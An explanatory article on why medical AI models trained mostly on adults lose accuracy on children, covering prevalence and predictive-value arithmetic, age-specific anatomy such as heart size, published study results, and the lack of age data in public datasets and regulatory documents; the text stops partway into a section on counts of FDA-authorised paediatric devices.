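# Warning clinicians when a medical AI model was not trained on patients like theirs

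## What is a training-population mismatch, and why does it make a model less reliable?

A clinical AI model takes data about a patient, such as a scan, blood results or past diagnoses, and returns a score, label or measurement for a clinician to use. Developers use an algorithm to derive the model's rules from the records of earlier patients. Those patients are the model's training population. A training-population mismatch occurs when a clinician uses the model on a type of patient who was rare or absent in that population. The standard example is a model trained on adults and used on a child.

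A mismatch is likely for children because public collections of medical images include few of them. Children are about 22% of the US population. A team led by researchers at Cincinnati Children's Hospital examined more than 200 of these collections and found that children accounted for less than 2% of the images with a known age (6,026 out of 512,608) (Cincinnati Children's, *Was This AI Tool Tested in Children?*, 2026).

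### The radiologists' warning of 2022

In 2022 the American College of Radiology issued a memorandum entitled *Triage Algorithms for Medical Imaging Pose a Safety Risk to Children*. A triage algorithm analyses each new scan before a radiologist opens it and moves scans with signs of an emergency, such as bleeding in the brain, to the top of the reading list. The College was concerned that algorithms trained on adults would move children's scans with important findings down the list and delay the children's care, according to the summary by Laborie, Lee and colleagues in *Performance of adult-trained artificial intelligence models in paediatric imaging* (2026).

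The delay can come about in two ways. If a hospital runs the algorithm on everyone, the algorithm may miss a child's bleed and leave that scan where it was while others move ahead of it. If the hospital runs it only on adults, which seems the cautious choice, every adult with a suspected bleed moves ahead of every waiting child, including a child with the same bleed. "You could be unknowingly deprioritizing pediatric patients with the same acute pathology," the Yale radiologist Joseph Cavallo told Hall (2026) in *Can AI Triage for CT Detection of Intracranial Hemorrhages Have an Impact*. Strictly, the adults-only arrangement involves no mismatch, because the model never processes a child's scan, and the harm comes from how the hospital avoids the mismatch. In *Pediatric Radiology AI Resources*, the American College of Radiology asks health systems that treat both adults and children to consider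 the effect on children before running a model only on adults.

Staff can also misread the absence of a flag. In *AI Was Not Designed for Pediatric Patients* (2022), Marla Sammer, chair of the College's working group on AI for children, wrote that she had heard of at least a couple of instances in which staff took a missing flag on a child's scan to mean that the algorithm had found nothing, when nobody had run it on the child. The College's catalogue then listed 193 imaging tools cleared by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator of medical devices. Six were for children, and none of the six did triage. The problem arises mainly in general hospitals, since children's hospitals perform only just over a quarter of children's CT scans, as Sammer noted in *Supporting Your Practice with AI Resources for Pediatric Radiology* (2022).

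We don't know how often this has hurt a child, because the warning rests on reasoning and a few anecdotes. Laborie and colleagues searched the literature up to June 2025 and found no original study of a triage tool in children. Cavallo, Sammer and colleagues have since tested one such tool, cleared for adults, on 1,996 head scans of children aged six and over, but they measured its accuracy, not how long patients waited. The mechanism is still plausible, and a hospital can check whether it is affected by comparing reporting times for children's scans before and after it switches on a triage tool.

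### From patient records to a figure on the screen

Several stages separate the training population from the clinician's patient, and information about who was in the data can be lost at each one. Developers start with cases whose answers they know, such as chest X-rays that radiologists have already marked as normal or abnormal. In training, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, often millions of them, until its outputs match the known answers as closely as possible. The developers then test the model on patients whose data was not used in training.

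A commercial model that counts as a medical device then needs a regulator's authorisation in the United States or a CE mark in Europe before it can be used. A hospital that builds its own model may instead rely on an internal committee for approval. Technicians connect the model to the imaging system or the electronic health record, where it works as clinical decision support, which is software that gives clinicians advice, scores or alerts about a particular patient. *AI Implementation in Pediatric Radiology for Patient Safety*, a statement by several paediatric imaging societies, recommends a pilot at this point. This can be a silent trial, in which the model runs on real patients' data but clinicians do not use its results in their care.

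Lunit INSIGHT, a CE-marked program for chest X-rays, illustrates what a clinician sees at the end of this process. *Diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence approved for adults* (Shin, Son and colleagues, 2022) studied it at a hospital in Yongin, South Korea. The program receives the X-ray as a standard image file and gives a percentage score for each of eight abnormalities, including collapsed lung and enlarged heart. If a score exceeds 15%, the clinician sees a copy of the X-ray with the suspicious area shaded, along with an abbreviation and the score. This output is several steps removed from the patients whose data shaped the model.

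### Three populations that need not coincide

Two other groups matter besides the training population. The validation population is the group of patients used to test the finished model. The intended population is the group of patients for whom the developer or regulator says clinicians may use the model.

Suppose a developer trains a pneumonia model on adults aged 18 to 80 at two city hospitals, tests it on people over 60 at a rural hospital, and obtains authorisation for everyone aged 12 and over. The authorisation covers a boy of 14, even though the model was neither trained nor tested on people his age. A woman of 30 resembles the training patients, but the test gives no direct evidence about people her age. A man of 85 is older than anyone in the training data, but he may be better served than either of them because the test included people like him and showed how the model performed.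 A good test on the right patients can resolve the doubt that a mismatch raises, which a broad training population cannot do by itself.

The developer of the Korean program trained it on adults' X-rays and intended it for patients aged 19 or older. Shin and colleagues then tested it on 2,273 X-rays from patients aged 0 to 18, so the validation population in their study was children, while the program's training and intended populations were still adults. A doctor who relied on it for a child would be using it off-label, or outside its authorised purpose. The opposite gap also occurs. Laborie and colleagues cite a count of 149 AI devices labelled for children in 2024, of which 22 had only adults in their validation data.

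A training-population mismatch is one kind of distribution shift, which is any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. A new scanner or another hospital's way of positioning patients can also cause a shift. Laborie and colleagues point out that the vast majority of imaging models lose some accuracy on any outside dataset. So if a model does worse on children at a second hospital, age may account for only part of the drop.

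### When the input looks different

An imaging model responds to patterns of brightness. Training adjusts its internal numbers to work for the shapes and textures in the training images, but does not constrain how the model responds to images unlike those. Fitting a line to data has the same problem. A line fitted to the heights of people aged 20 to 50 is nearly flat. It describes those adults well but wrongly predicts that a two-year-old is about 170 centimetres tall.

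Children's chests differ from adults' in ways that affect such a model. Laborie and colleagues list a more barrel-shaped chest, smaller lung volumes, blurring from movement, and a hazy background in children who cannot hold their breath on request. A program that looks for nodules, small round spots in the lung, must find them against this unfamiliar background. In infants, the lungs are triangular, the diaphragm sits higher and the heart is proportionally larger, and programs that outline the lungs make errors.

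A model's reliability depends on whether an image looks like those it was trained on, and the patient's age is only sometimes a good guide to that. One model in the same review outlined structures in the head and neck for radiotherapy. It did equally well in adults and children when the head was in the standard position and failed in both when it was not, so checking the patient's age would not have caught any of those failures.

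### When the condition is rarer or commoner

A model can work exactly as well in a new population as in the old one and still mislead, because the meaning of a positive result depends on how common the condition is. Sensitivity is the share of patients with a condition whom the model flags. Specificity is the share of patients without it whom the model leaves unflagged. The clinician looking at a flag wants to know something else: how likely this flag is to be right. That figure, the positive predictive value, also depends on prevalence, the share of patients who have the condition:

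positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

Counting heads makes the formula easier to follow. Take 1,000 patients and a model with 90% sensitivity.

| Prevalence and specificity | Patients with the condition | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% prevalence, 90% specificity | 200 | 180 | 80 | 69% |
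| 1% prevalence, 90% specificity | 10 | 9 | 99 | 8% |
| 1% prevalence, 50% specificity | 10 | 9 | 495 | under 2% |

The model is the same in the top and middle rows, but the condition is rarer in the middle row, so healthy patients account for most of the flags. The bottom row also has lower specificity, which happens when healthy patients in the new group resemble sick patients in the old one. A clinician used to the top row, where about two in three flags are correct, would then be trusting flags of which more than 98 in 100 are false.

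When a condition is more common than it was in the training population, a larger share of the patients the model does not flag will have it. At 90% sensitivity and specificity, about 3% of unflagged patients have the condition when prevalence is 20%, and 10% have it when prevalence is 50%.

The same thing happened in the Korean study, where only 20 of the 2,273 X-rays, or 0.9%, showed an enlarged heart. The program had 90% sensitivity and 94% specificity for that finding, but only 11.7% of its flags were right. Rarity alone does not explain this. Collapsed lung was also uncommon, at 3% of X-rays, but the program's specificity for it was 99.6%, and 89.2% of those flags were right. With the same specificity for enlarged hearts, about two-thirds of the heart flags would have been correct. Rarity and a loss of specificity multiply each other's effect, and a tool can often still be useful when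 only one of them is present.

In the head-scan study that Hall reports, the triage tool had a sensitivity of 94.2% and a specificity of 94.7% in children aged six and over, and 62.5% of its flags were correct. These figures imply that about 8.6% of the scans showed a bleed. At a hospital where 1% of children's scans show a bleed, only about 15% of the tool's flags would be correct, even with the same sensitivity and specificity.

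### When the same input means something else

An accurate measurement can lead to a wrong conclusion, as with heart size on a chest X-ray. Radiologists assess heart size using the cardiothoracic ratio, which is the greatest width of the heart divided by the greatest inner width of the chest. In adults, the normal range is 0.42 to 0.50, and a higher ratio may indicate cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, according to *Radiological Cardiothoracic Ratio in Evidence-Based Medicine*.

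Newborns have wider hearts relative to their chests than adults do. Kim, Yu and Chung, in *Heart size in new-born infants*, found an average ratio of about 0.52 in 238 normal newborns, so the typical healthy baby in their sample was over the adult limit. Sources disagree on the limit for newborns. Barnes and Pilling, in a review of newborns' X-rays, put it at 0.55, Shin and colleagues use 0.60, and the clinical reference site GPnotebook gives 0.66 in *Cardiothoracic ratio*. A newborn with a ratio of 0.57 is abnormal by the first limit and normal by the other two. Differences in technique may partly explain the range, because the heart looks larger when the X-ray beam enters from the front than when it enters from the back. All three limits are above the adult limit, which is enough to cause the error.

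In a case reported by Shin and colleagues, a program trained on adults flagged an enlarged heart, with a score of 56%, in a three-month-old boy. His cardiothoracic ratio, the width of the heart divided by the width of the chest, was 50%, which is normal for his age. The program may have read the image correctly but judged it by adult standards, under which 50% is borderline.

The Cincinnati team used four large public sets of adult X-rays to train models to detect enlarged hearts, then ran the models on X-rays of healthy children. The models wrongly flagged the youngest most often, especially those under two. According to AuntMinnie's *Children 'almost invisible' in public imaging datasets*, the pattern persisted after the researchers adjusted for differences in image contrast between children's and adults' X-rays, so making children's X-rays look more like adults' would probably not help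 much. Contrast is only one difference between the images, so the adjustment does not rule out other effects of appearance. But the result fits the simpler explanation that the models had learned an adult definition of "too large".

Other normal features of childhood cause the same problem. Growing vertebrae are often slightly wedge-shaped, and Laborie and colleagues report that programs built to find spinal fractures in adults frequently mistake this shape for a fracture. Models that use numbers from the health record have the same problem, because a resting pulse of 140 is normal in a newborn but alarming in an adult. Better images or measurements won't fix these errors, because the model needs to know the patient's age and to have learned what changes with age.

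### Why the score still looks confident

Unless its developers add a separate check, a model usually has no way to indicate that a patient is unlike any in its training data. Most models that sort patients into categories end in a formula that converts the output of earlier stages into a number between 0 and 1. The formula returns a number for any input in the right format.

An invented model with a single input makes the arithmetic visible. Let r be the cardiothoracic ratio and let the model's score for an enlarged heart be

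score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−50 × (r − 0.50)))

An adult with a ratio of 0.45 scores 8%, one at the limit of 0.50 scores 50%, and one at 0.55 scores 92%. These scores are sensible for adults. But the average healthy newborn in Kim and colleagues' sample, with a ratio of about 0.52, scores 77%, and a healthy newborn at 0.55 scores 92%, the same as the adult. The score rises as the ratio goes further above the limit that separates "normal" from "enlarged". The formula does not account for how much a patient differs from the training patients, and an unusual patient can easily be far on the wrong side of the limit, where scores are highest.

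Shin and colleagues reproduce an X-ray of a 17-month-old boy with pneumonia, in which the program marked the diseased patch of lung with a score of 91%. In another X-ray, of a healthy four-month-old girl, it marked her thymus as diseased lung and a nodule, with a score of 88%. *Upfront Thoracic Magnetic Resonance Imaging for the Evaluation of Thymic Lesions* explains that the thymus, a gland in the upper chest, appears on infants' X-rays as a pale, sail-shaped shadow and is rarely visible after the age of eight. Adult X-rays would have given the program few examples of a normal thymus. A clinician could not tell from the two scores which finding was true.

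A model's scores also depend on how common the condition was in its training data. A model trained where 20% of patients had the condition may learn to give a certain pattern a score of 69%. Where only 1% have it, the correct score for the same pattern is 8%, by the arithmetic of the table above, but the model will keep returning 69% until someone recalibrates it. The cut-off for showing a result may also have been set for a different population. The vendor set the 15% threshold used in the Korean program for adults, and Shin and colleagues acknowledge that it may not suit children.

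### "Child" is not one group

A single warning for all children is not enough, because children of different ages differ too much. As Sammer points out in the American College of Radiology's *The Imaging Order*, a newborn has little in common with a 17-year-old and also differs from a three-year-old. The features behind the errors above change at different speeds. The thymus fades from view over several years, while breath-holding depends on whether the child can follow an instruction. An X-ray of a 16-year-old boy may look much like those of the adults in the training data, while a baby's may look very different. Consistent with this, the errors that Shin and colleagues recorded were clustered in children aged two and under.

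Researchers use different age ranges to define children. Laborie and colleagues counted patients under 21 and Shin and colleagues those up to 18, while the head-scan study covered ages 6 to 17, leaving out the infants and toddlers for whom adult-trained models tend to do worst. A model described as "tested in children" may therefore never have been tested on a baby. A useful statement gives the ages in years, and probably in months for the first two years of life.

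Adults can also fall outside a training population. In pregnancy, the abdomen pushes the heart into a more horizontal position and can make the cardiothoracic ratio misleadingly high, according to e-SAFE's *Cardiothoracic Ratio*, a teaching resource for anaesthetists. In intensive care, portable X-ray machines can magnify the heart's shadow, so *Comparative Evaluation of Feature Selection Strategies for ICU Mortality Prediction* treats the ratio from such images as a raw variable and not as a diagnosis. Very old age and ethnicity may also affect what the ratio means. *Radiographic determination of cardiomegaly using cardiothoracic ratio and transverse cardiac diameter* (Brakohiapa, Botwe and colleagues, 2017) used 1,047 X-rays of adults aged 21 to 80 to examine whether one limit for heart size can serve all ages and both sexes. A difference between populations does not always change what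 a measurement means. In a separate study of almost 2,000 patients in Ghana, for example, the average normal ratio was below the usual limit of 0.50. But an average does not show how many healthy people there exceed the limit, and a model would flag those people by mistake.

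## How much accuracy do models lose in patients they were not trained on?

Imaging models trained on adults nearly always do worse on children, but how much worse depends on the task, the child's age and how researchers score the model. Some models lose no accuracy, while others miss most of what they would find in an adult, and a few do little better than chance on infants.

### How researchers score a model

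Sensitivity and specificity depend on the cut-off at which a model flags a patient, but another common measure, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), does not. AUROC is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen patient with the condition a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. A model that ranks every pair correctly has an AUROC of 100%, and one that guesses at random has an AUROC of 50%.

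Suppose three sick patients score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three healthy patients score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. The model scores the sick patient higher in eight of the nine possible pairs of one sick and one healthy patient, so its AUROC is 8 ÷ 9, or 89%. The exception is the pair in which the sick patient scores 0.4 and the healthy patient scores 0.5. Now suppose the model gives similar patients in a new population half those scores. The order stays the same, so the AUROC is still 89%. But a hospital that flags every score above 0.5 would catch two of the three sick patients in the first population and none in the second.

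The Korean team got a similar result when it retested the Lunit chest X-ray program in 2024. For four findings in children of all ages, the program's AUROC was between 97.3% and 99.6%, according to Laborie and colleagues. But at the vendor's adult cut-off of 15%, it found only half of the collapsed lungs in children up to about two years old. A high AUROC in children is therefore not enough to show that a program works for them at its default settings.

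Models that outline organs need another measure, the Dice score. It is twice the area shared by the model's outline and an expert's, divided by the sum of the two areas. Two outlines that each cover 100 pixels and share 80 have a Dice score of 0.80. A perfect match scores 1, and outlines that do not overlap score 0.

### Twenty studies of adult-trained models in children

Laborie and colleagues screened 5,642 abstracts and found 20 studies that had run an adult-oriented imaging model on patients under 21 without first retraining it. By their count, performance fell in all but two. The number of children in each study ranged from 30 or fewer to several thousand. These are some of the results in their review:

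| Task | Measure | Adults | Children | Children's ages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding lung nodules on CT, older program | Sensitivity | 83.9% | 68.4% | 4–17 |
| Finding lung nodules on CT, neural network | Sensitivity | 95.5% | 53.1% | 4–17 |
| Finding lung nodules on CT, commercial program | Sensitivity | 68–100% | 26–39% | 12–18 |
| Finding spinal fractures on X-ray | Sensitivity | up to 94% | 18% | 5–15 |
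| Recognising pneumonia on X-ray | AUROC | 95% | 82% | 1–5 |
| Outlining abdominal organs on CT | Dice | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0–16 |
| Outlining stroke damage on MRI, best of three models | Dice | 0.79 | 0.57 | 1–4 |
| Outlining the lungs on X-ray | Dice | 0.95 | 0.37 | under 2 |
| Outlining the lungs on X-ray | Dice | 0.95 | 0.94 | 11–17 |

Programs that search an image for small abnormalities lost the most accuracy. For nodule detection, the review reports a sensitivity of 68–100% in adults and 26–68% in children. The adult range comes largely from earlier studies of other patients, so the gap between the ranges is not a measured loss of accuracy.

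The first two rows are a fairer comparison. Hardie and colleagues ran two programs on CT scans of adults and children, and set each program to allow two false alarms per scan. The older program, which relied on image features that programmers had chosen by hand, lost 15.5 percentage points of sensitivity in children, while the neural network lost 42.4. The neural network was clearly better in adults but clearly worse in children, so a hospital that chose between them on adult results would have chosen the wrong program for its younger patients.

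Hardie and colleagues attributed the drop to the children's smaller nodules, which averaged 5.4 mm across, compared with 11.0 mm in adults. The commercial program also missed many small nodules. On CT images 1 mm thick, it found 39% of all nodules but 68% of those large enough to fall within its design limits. On images 3 mm thick, it found 26% and 49%. All 30 of those patients were aged 12 to 18, so a large loss is possible even in teenagers close to adult build. Telling clinicians the smallest nodule size the program was designed to detect would have been more informative than telling them the ages of its training patients.

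In most other tasks, models did worst on the youngest children. The lung-outlining model scored 0.94 in teenagers, 0.83 in children aged 2 to 10 and 0.37 in those under two. A model for outlining organs on CT had Dice scores of 0.80 to 0.92 in adults, depending on the organ, and 0.07 to 0.65 in children aged two and under, where the lowest score means the outline barely overlapped the real organ.

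In the 2022 Korean study, the Lunit program's errors were concentrated in the youngest children. The program was 87.5% accurate in children, compared with the 97–99% the vendor reported for adults. Children aged two and under accounted for 81.5% of the wrong results. When the researchers left out that age group and the enlarged-heart finding, accuracy rose to 96.9%, close to the adult level. False alarms were common in the full sample. The program flagged 433 of the 2,273 X-rays, and the radiologist judged 171 of those, about four in ten, to be normal, according to HealthITAnalytics.

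In the spinal study in the table, the software missed about four in five of the children's fractures. It raised few false alarms, with a specificity of 97%, even though growing vertebrae are normally wedge-shaped and could be mistaken for fractures. The upper part of the chest spine, where children's fractures often occur, showed up poorly on the X-rays. The software is only semi-automated, so some of the error may come from its operators, who agreed with one another only moderately.

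The two exceptions were the head-and-neck outlining model described earlier and AI-Thyroid, which predicts from ultrasound whether a thyroid lump is cancerous.

"All but two" is imprecise, however. A brain-outlining model had a Dice score of 0.82 in children aged two to four, above the adult benchmarks of 0.715 to 0.760. The reviewers may have counted this as a loss of accuracy because retraining on children's scans raised the score further. The test included only about six children. In another of the spinal studies, overall sensitivity was 80%, within the adult range of 71–100%, but sensitivity for mild fractures was 46%.

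The 20 studies also cover fewer independent groups of children than their number suggests. Laborie and colleagues counted 16 groups, because some teams published more than once on the same patients. The number is probably nearer 13, because more of the studies overlap. Two pneumonia studies used the same 5,856 X-rays from a hospital in Guangzhou, two studies of organ outlining drew on one public collection of 359 CT scans, and two studies of lung outlining appear to share 161 X-rays.

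The reviewers did not calculate an average loss because the tasks and measures differed too much. An average would also have hidden the most important variation. It would probably have understated the loss in infants, because most of the studies looked at school-age children and teenagers.

### False alarms about healthy hearts

The Cincinnati team's experiment on heart size shows in more detail how errors change with age. The team published the final version in *Nature Health* in April 2026. The earlier preprint, *Lack of children in public medical imaging data* (Erdman, Heller and colleagues, 2025), describes the method.

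The researchers trained the same type of neural network separately on each of the four mainly adult collections, one from Vietnam, one from Spain and two from the United States. For each model, they chose the cut-off that gave the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity on a separate set of patients from the same collection. This standard method tuned every model to mainly adult patients.

The team ran the finished models on healthy adults and on healthy children aged 0 to 10 from a children's hospital in Vietnam. Nobody in either group had an enlarged heart, so any the models flagged were false alarms. False alarms were more frequent the younger the child, whichever dataset the model was trained on, but followed no consistent pattern with age in adults.

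The false alarm rate fell with age, with a correlation of −0.93, where −1 would be a perfect straight-line fall. The researchers had first put the four models' rates on a common scale, so the correlation shows how steadily the rates fell, not how high they were. In a Microsoft Research post with the same title as the preprint, Lu, Hua and Erdman report an error rate of up to 50% in children aged 0 to 1.

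The models raised more false alarms for babies than for eight-year-olds, which is some of the best evidence that age itself causes errors. All the children came from one hospital, so a change of hospital cannot explain the difference. The X-rays were all taken with the beam entering from the back, which rules out the apparent enlargement that occurs when the beam enters from the front. The trend appeared even in the model trained on adults from Vietnam, the children's own country.

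The experiment included no child with a truly enlarged heart, so it did not measure how many real cases the models would miss. The team also built the models for research, and a commercial product may do better. The Lunit program wrongly flagged only about 6% of children without an enlarged heart, though that figure combines babies and teenagers.

### Newer and larger models

Much broader training might help models cope better with patients unlike those they were trained on. *From Adults to Children* (Inácio, Proença and Neves, 2026) tested six foundation models, which are large networks that developers first train on a vast general collection of data and later adapt to particular tasks. It also tested two older image-recognition networks, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0.

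The researchers adapted all eight models to chest X-rays using about 15,000 images from a Vietnamese collection, all of adults. The models predicted five labels: pneumonia, tuberculosis, lung tumour, other disease and no finding. The researchers then tested them on new adult X-rays from the same collection and on children's X-rays from a second Vietnamese collection.

They adapted each model in three ways. The lightest method trained only a final layer on top of the original network, and the heaviest retrained the whole network. The table shows the results of the heaviest method, averaged over the five labels and three training runs.

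| Model | Material used in first training | AUROC in adults | AUROC in children | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAD-DINO | Chest X-rays | 93.2% | 78.8% | 14.4 |
| MedCLIP | Medical images and text | 92.4% | 76.5% | 15.9 |
| DenseNet-121 | Everyday photographs | 88.4% | 66.4% | 22.0 |
| BioViL-T | X-rays and their reports | 87.9% | 68.2% | 19.7 |
| BiomedCLIP | Biomedical images and text | 86.0% | 71.7% | 14.3 |
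| DINOv2 | Everyday photographs | 84.7% | 71.1% | 13.6 |
| CLIP | Everyday images and text | 81.7% | 68.5% | 13.2 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Everyday photographs | 75.4% | 50.8% | 24.6 |

Every model did at least 10 points worse on children than on adults with all three methods of adaptation. Inácio and colleagues report that the best models had an AUROC of about 92% in adults and 78% in children. This means that, of every 100 pairs of one sick and one healthy patient, such a model would rank about 8 in the wrong order among adults and 22 among children. Averaged over all eight models, the AUROC in children was between 61% and 69%, depending on the method of adaptation.

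The models that did best on adults also tended to do best on children, but the size of the drop was hard to predict. With the lightest method, BiomedCLIP and DINOv2 scored almost the same in adults, at 85% and 83%, but in children BiomedCLIP fell to 75% and DINOv2 to 57%. BioViL-T fell from 81% to 39%, which is worse than guessing, because on average it tended to rank children without a finding above children with it. BioViL-T had been trained on X-rays and radiologists' reports, so training on medical material did not prevent the drop.

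When the researchers retrained DenseNet-121 three times from different random starting points, the standard deviation of its AUROC was about half a point in adults and about 8 points in children. Two versions of a model can therefore score nearly the same in adults but differ widely in children, and a developer who tests only on adults cannot tell whether it is selling the version that works better in children.

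The drop of about 14 points reflects more than age. The adult and child images came from different collections, and Inácio and colleagues state that they cannot separate age from other differences between the two, such as how staff took the images. The labelling also differed. Three radiologists read each adult training image, and a disease counted as present if any of them reported it, whereas a single radiologist labelled each child's image. Some findings were so rare in the children that the scores for those findings are unreliable, but they count as much in the average as the others.

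### Two thyroid programs with different results

A program developed at Duke University to assess thyroid lumps on ultrasound caught about the same share of cancers in younger patients as in adults but raised false alarms more often. In a test on 139 younger patients, each with one lump, its sensitivity was 87.5% and its specificity 36.1%, according to the Duke dissertation *Machine Learning Methods for the Analysis of Thyroid Nodule Ultrasound Images*. In an earlier test on 99 lumps in adults, the figures were 87% and 52%.

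Of the 139 lumps, 56 were cancerous and 83 were benign. The program flagged 49 of the cancers and 53 of the benign lumps. At their average rates, radiologists relying on their overall impression would have caught about 33 of the cancers and wrongly suspected about 17 of the benign lumps. The program therefore found about 16 more cancers but also raised about 36 more false alarms. The dissertation describes this as a possible advantage in screening, because an untreated cancer has longer to do damage in a young person. With a specificity of 36%, however, the program could still lead to many needless biopsies if doctors acted on every flag.

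The study included patients up to age 21, and half were older than 17 and a half, so they were not typical children. The drop in specificity is also uncertain because the adult figure is based on so few lumps.

AI-Thyroid, the exception in the review, did almost as well in patients under 18 as in adults. Its AUROC was 91–93% in two groups of young patients, one in South Korea and one in the United States, compared with 92–94% in earlier adult studies. The result held even though 41% of lumps were cancerous in one group and 18% in the other. Its developers had already tested it in adults at many hospitals, which may have helped, but the two studies differ in too many ways to be sure. The patients' average age was 15.5, so the result is weak evidence of how well the model works in young children.

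### How much of the loss comes from age?

A model can lose accuracy when it is used at a different hospital, as well as when it is used on patients of a different age. To separate the two effects, an experiment could take a model trained on adults and test it on adults and children at both the hospital that supplied the training data and a second hospital. The difference in accuracy between the two adult groups would show the effect of changing hospitals, and the further drop from adults to children at the second hospital would show the effect of age.

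No study described here has that full design, but some show how large the loss can be when age stays the same. In one systematic review, 70 of 86 imaging algorithms (81%) did worse on outside data than on their developers' data. *Deep learning for tubes and lines detection in critical illness* (Wongveerasin, Tongdee and Saiviroonporn, 2024) cites that figure and adds a severe example of its own.

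One model checks chest X-rays for misplaced breathing tubes, feeding tubes and central lines (catheters placed in large veins near the heart). Its design had won a competition run by the Royal Australian and New Zealand College of Radiologists. After training on the competition's X-rays, the model had an AUROC of 96.7% on other X-rays from the same source. On 303 adults in intensive care at a Bangkok hospital, its average AUROC fell to 70%. This 27-point drop is larger than the average drop from adults to children for any of the three methods Inácio and colleagues tested, though the tasks are too different for a strict comparison.

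Even this loss is only partly due to unfamiliar patients. On feeding tubes, the model's AUROC was 54%, little better than guessing, but two senior trainee radiologists reached only 60% and 61% on the same images. Patients in intensive care have more tubes and more advanced disease, so their X-rays are harder for anyone to read. The model's score is also very uncertain, because only 39 of the patients had feeding tubes and only two of those tubes were clearly misplaced. On breathing tubes, the model was clearly worse than the radiologists, scoring 72% against their 83% and 85%. Comparing a model with clinicians on the same images helps show whether the model is poor or the task is hard, but most of the studies of children lack this comparison.

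For children, the clearest evidence about age comes from comparisons within a single hospital, because differences between hospitals cannot explain the results. In such comparisons, the false alarms about healthy hearts rose as patients' age fell, and the lung-outlining model got steadily worse from teenagers to infants. The head-and-neck model, also tested within one hospital, was no less accurate in children than in adults, but that study included only 26 children.

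Another approach is to compare a model trained mostly on adults with models trained on children, using the same images. One pneumonia model, whose training data included fewer than 5% children, had an AUROC of 74% on the Guangzhou X-rays. Models trained on children reached 91–99% on that collection, so the images were not too hard to classify. But if those models were trained on other X-rays from the collection, they also had the advantage of training data from the same hospital, and the gap overstates the effect of age.

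These results suggest that age is a major cause of error in children under about two, at least for chest X-rays and outlining organs. In teenagers, image thickness, the size of the abnormality and the change of hospital may matter as much as age, or more. A warning based on age alone would therefore be well founded for a baby but much less so for a 16-year-old.

### Heart tracings and written advice

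All of these measurements concern images and may not apply to models that use other data, such as electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity. *An ECG foundation model for generalizable cardiac function prediction across the lifespan* (2026) describes a model that was first trained mostly on children's recordings and transferred efficiently to other hospitals and ages. A model trained mainly on children can therefore still be useful for adults, but this does not show that an ECG model trained on adults would work in children.

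Language models produce text, and they can fail in ways that an AUROC does not measure. Laborie and colleagues left these models out of their review but list several concerns about them. A model that drafts notes or advises on care might get a child's drug dose wrong, overlook a developmental milestone relevant at the patient's age, or miss the combination of signs that points to a rare childhood disease. These concerns are reasons to test such models on children, but they are not estimates of how often the models fail.

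### Whether the errors have harmed patients

None of the studies of children described here measured harm. The 20 studies in the review were all retrospective. Researchers ran the models on stored images, so no result affected a child's care. The heart-size experiment and the foundation-model comparison also used existing collections. Laborie and colleagues consider such studies a first step and call for cautious trials in real care, even for models that look accurate on stored images.

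A model's error rate alone is not enough to calculate how often patients are harmed, because a clinician usually decides how to act on the model's output. A radiologist who knows what a baby's heart looks like may dismiss a false alarm in seconds, while a less experienced doctor may order more tests. If the model misses a nodule, the error does no harm as long as the radiologist sees it.

The Bangkok study gives a small indication of how a model's accuracy can affect the clinicians who use it. The two trainees read the X-rays again with the output of an improved version of the model on the screen. The model was still poor at feeding tubes, with an AUROC of 59%, and the trainees' scores on those tubes barely changed, from 61% to 60% and from 60% to 59%. On breathing tubes, where the model was more useful, their scores rose from 83% to 92% and from 85% to 89%. Two trainees are far too few to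 settle the matter, and both were senior enough to have their own views on where a tube should be.

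## Can a clinician find out today whom a model was trained and tested on?

Clinicians often cannot find out whom a model was trained and tested on, and the training patients are harder to find out about than the test patients. The FDA publishes documents on nearly all the AI devices it authorises, but only about a quarter of devices have documents that give any ages for the patients in the manufacturer's tests. Some developers could not give the ages of their training patients even if a clinician asked, because they received the images without ages.

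### Ages missing from public datasets

Researchers who build imaging models often start from public collections of images. In their preprint, Erdman and colleagues checked 46 papers from the 2023 and 2024 meetings of a conference on deep learning for medical images. Thirty-seven of the papers used public data, and only seven of the 46 gave patients' ages.

The published version of the review covers 203 public collections. A third of them record no ages, according to AuntMinnie. Children make up under 2% (1.2%) of the patients in the 135 collections with usable ages. Cincinnati Children's mistakenly describes both figures as shares of images.

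Children make up 22% of the US population but account for only about 4% of imaging examinations. Even against that smaller share, the public collections include less than a third as many children as one would expect. The shortage varies by type of scan, with about 6 adult images for every child's image in ultrasound, 128 in X-ray, 298 in MRI and 317 in CT.

Even the ratio for ultrasound is less reassuring than it looks, because every child's ultrasound image in the preprint's 180 collections came from a single collection of heart scans. A developer who wanted ultrasound images of children's kidneys would have found none in the 180 collections. Similarly, 70% of the children's X-rays came from one collection for estimating bone age.

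Of the collections that record age, the best give each patient's age. Others give age bands such as 20–30, an average in an accompanying paper, or only a description such as "adult patients". An average is little help here, because a group with a mean age of 45 may or may not include a few ten-year-olds.

Researchers also lose ages when they merge collections, although the evidence is only eight cases, all from the preprint. Sixteen of the 180 collections reused images from older public ones. In eight of those 16, the older collections had recorded ages, and the people who compiled the new collection left them out every time.

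The developers of MedSAM, a foundation model that outlines structures in medical images, combined 26 public collections into a dataset of nearly 1.6 million pairs of images and outlines. The dataset does not include the patients' ages. Erdman and colleagues went back to the original collections and estimated that 14 of the 8,508 patients were children. A determined researcher can therefore sometimes recover patients' ages, but only if the original collection recorded them.

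In their Microsoft Research post, Erdman and colleagues suggest that people who compile datasets may leave ages out because they don't think age matters, or because they fear it could help someone identify a patient. The risk of identification is a real difficulty, but age bands would reduce it and still show whether children were present.

We don't know how much of this applies to commercial products, because companies may also train on data they obtain privately from hospitals. In *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications*, Zapotoczny, Goyal and colleagues (2026) could not consistently determine from public FDA documents where a device's training data came from. Clinicians cannot look up the training population for many products on the market.

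### Two counts of devices for children

A clinician can at least look up which patients a model is intended for. Two teams have counted the AI devices that the FDA has authorised for children, but their totals, 149 and 42, seem to contradict each other.

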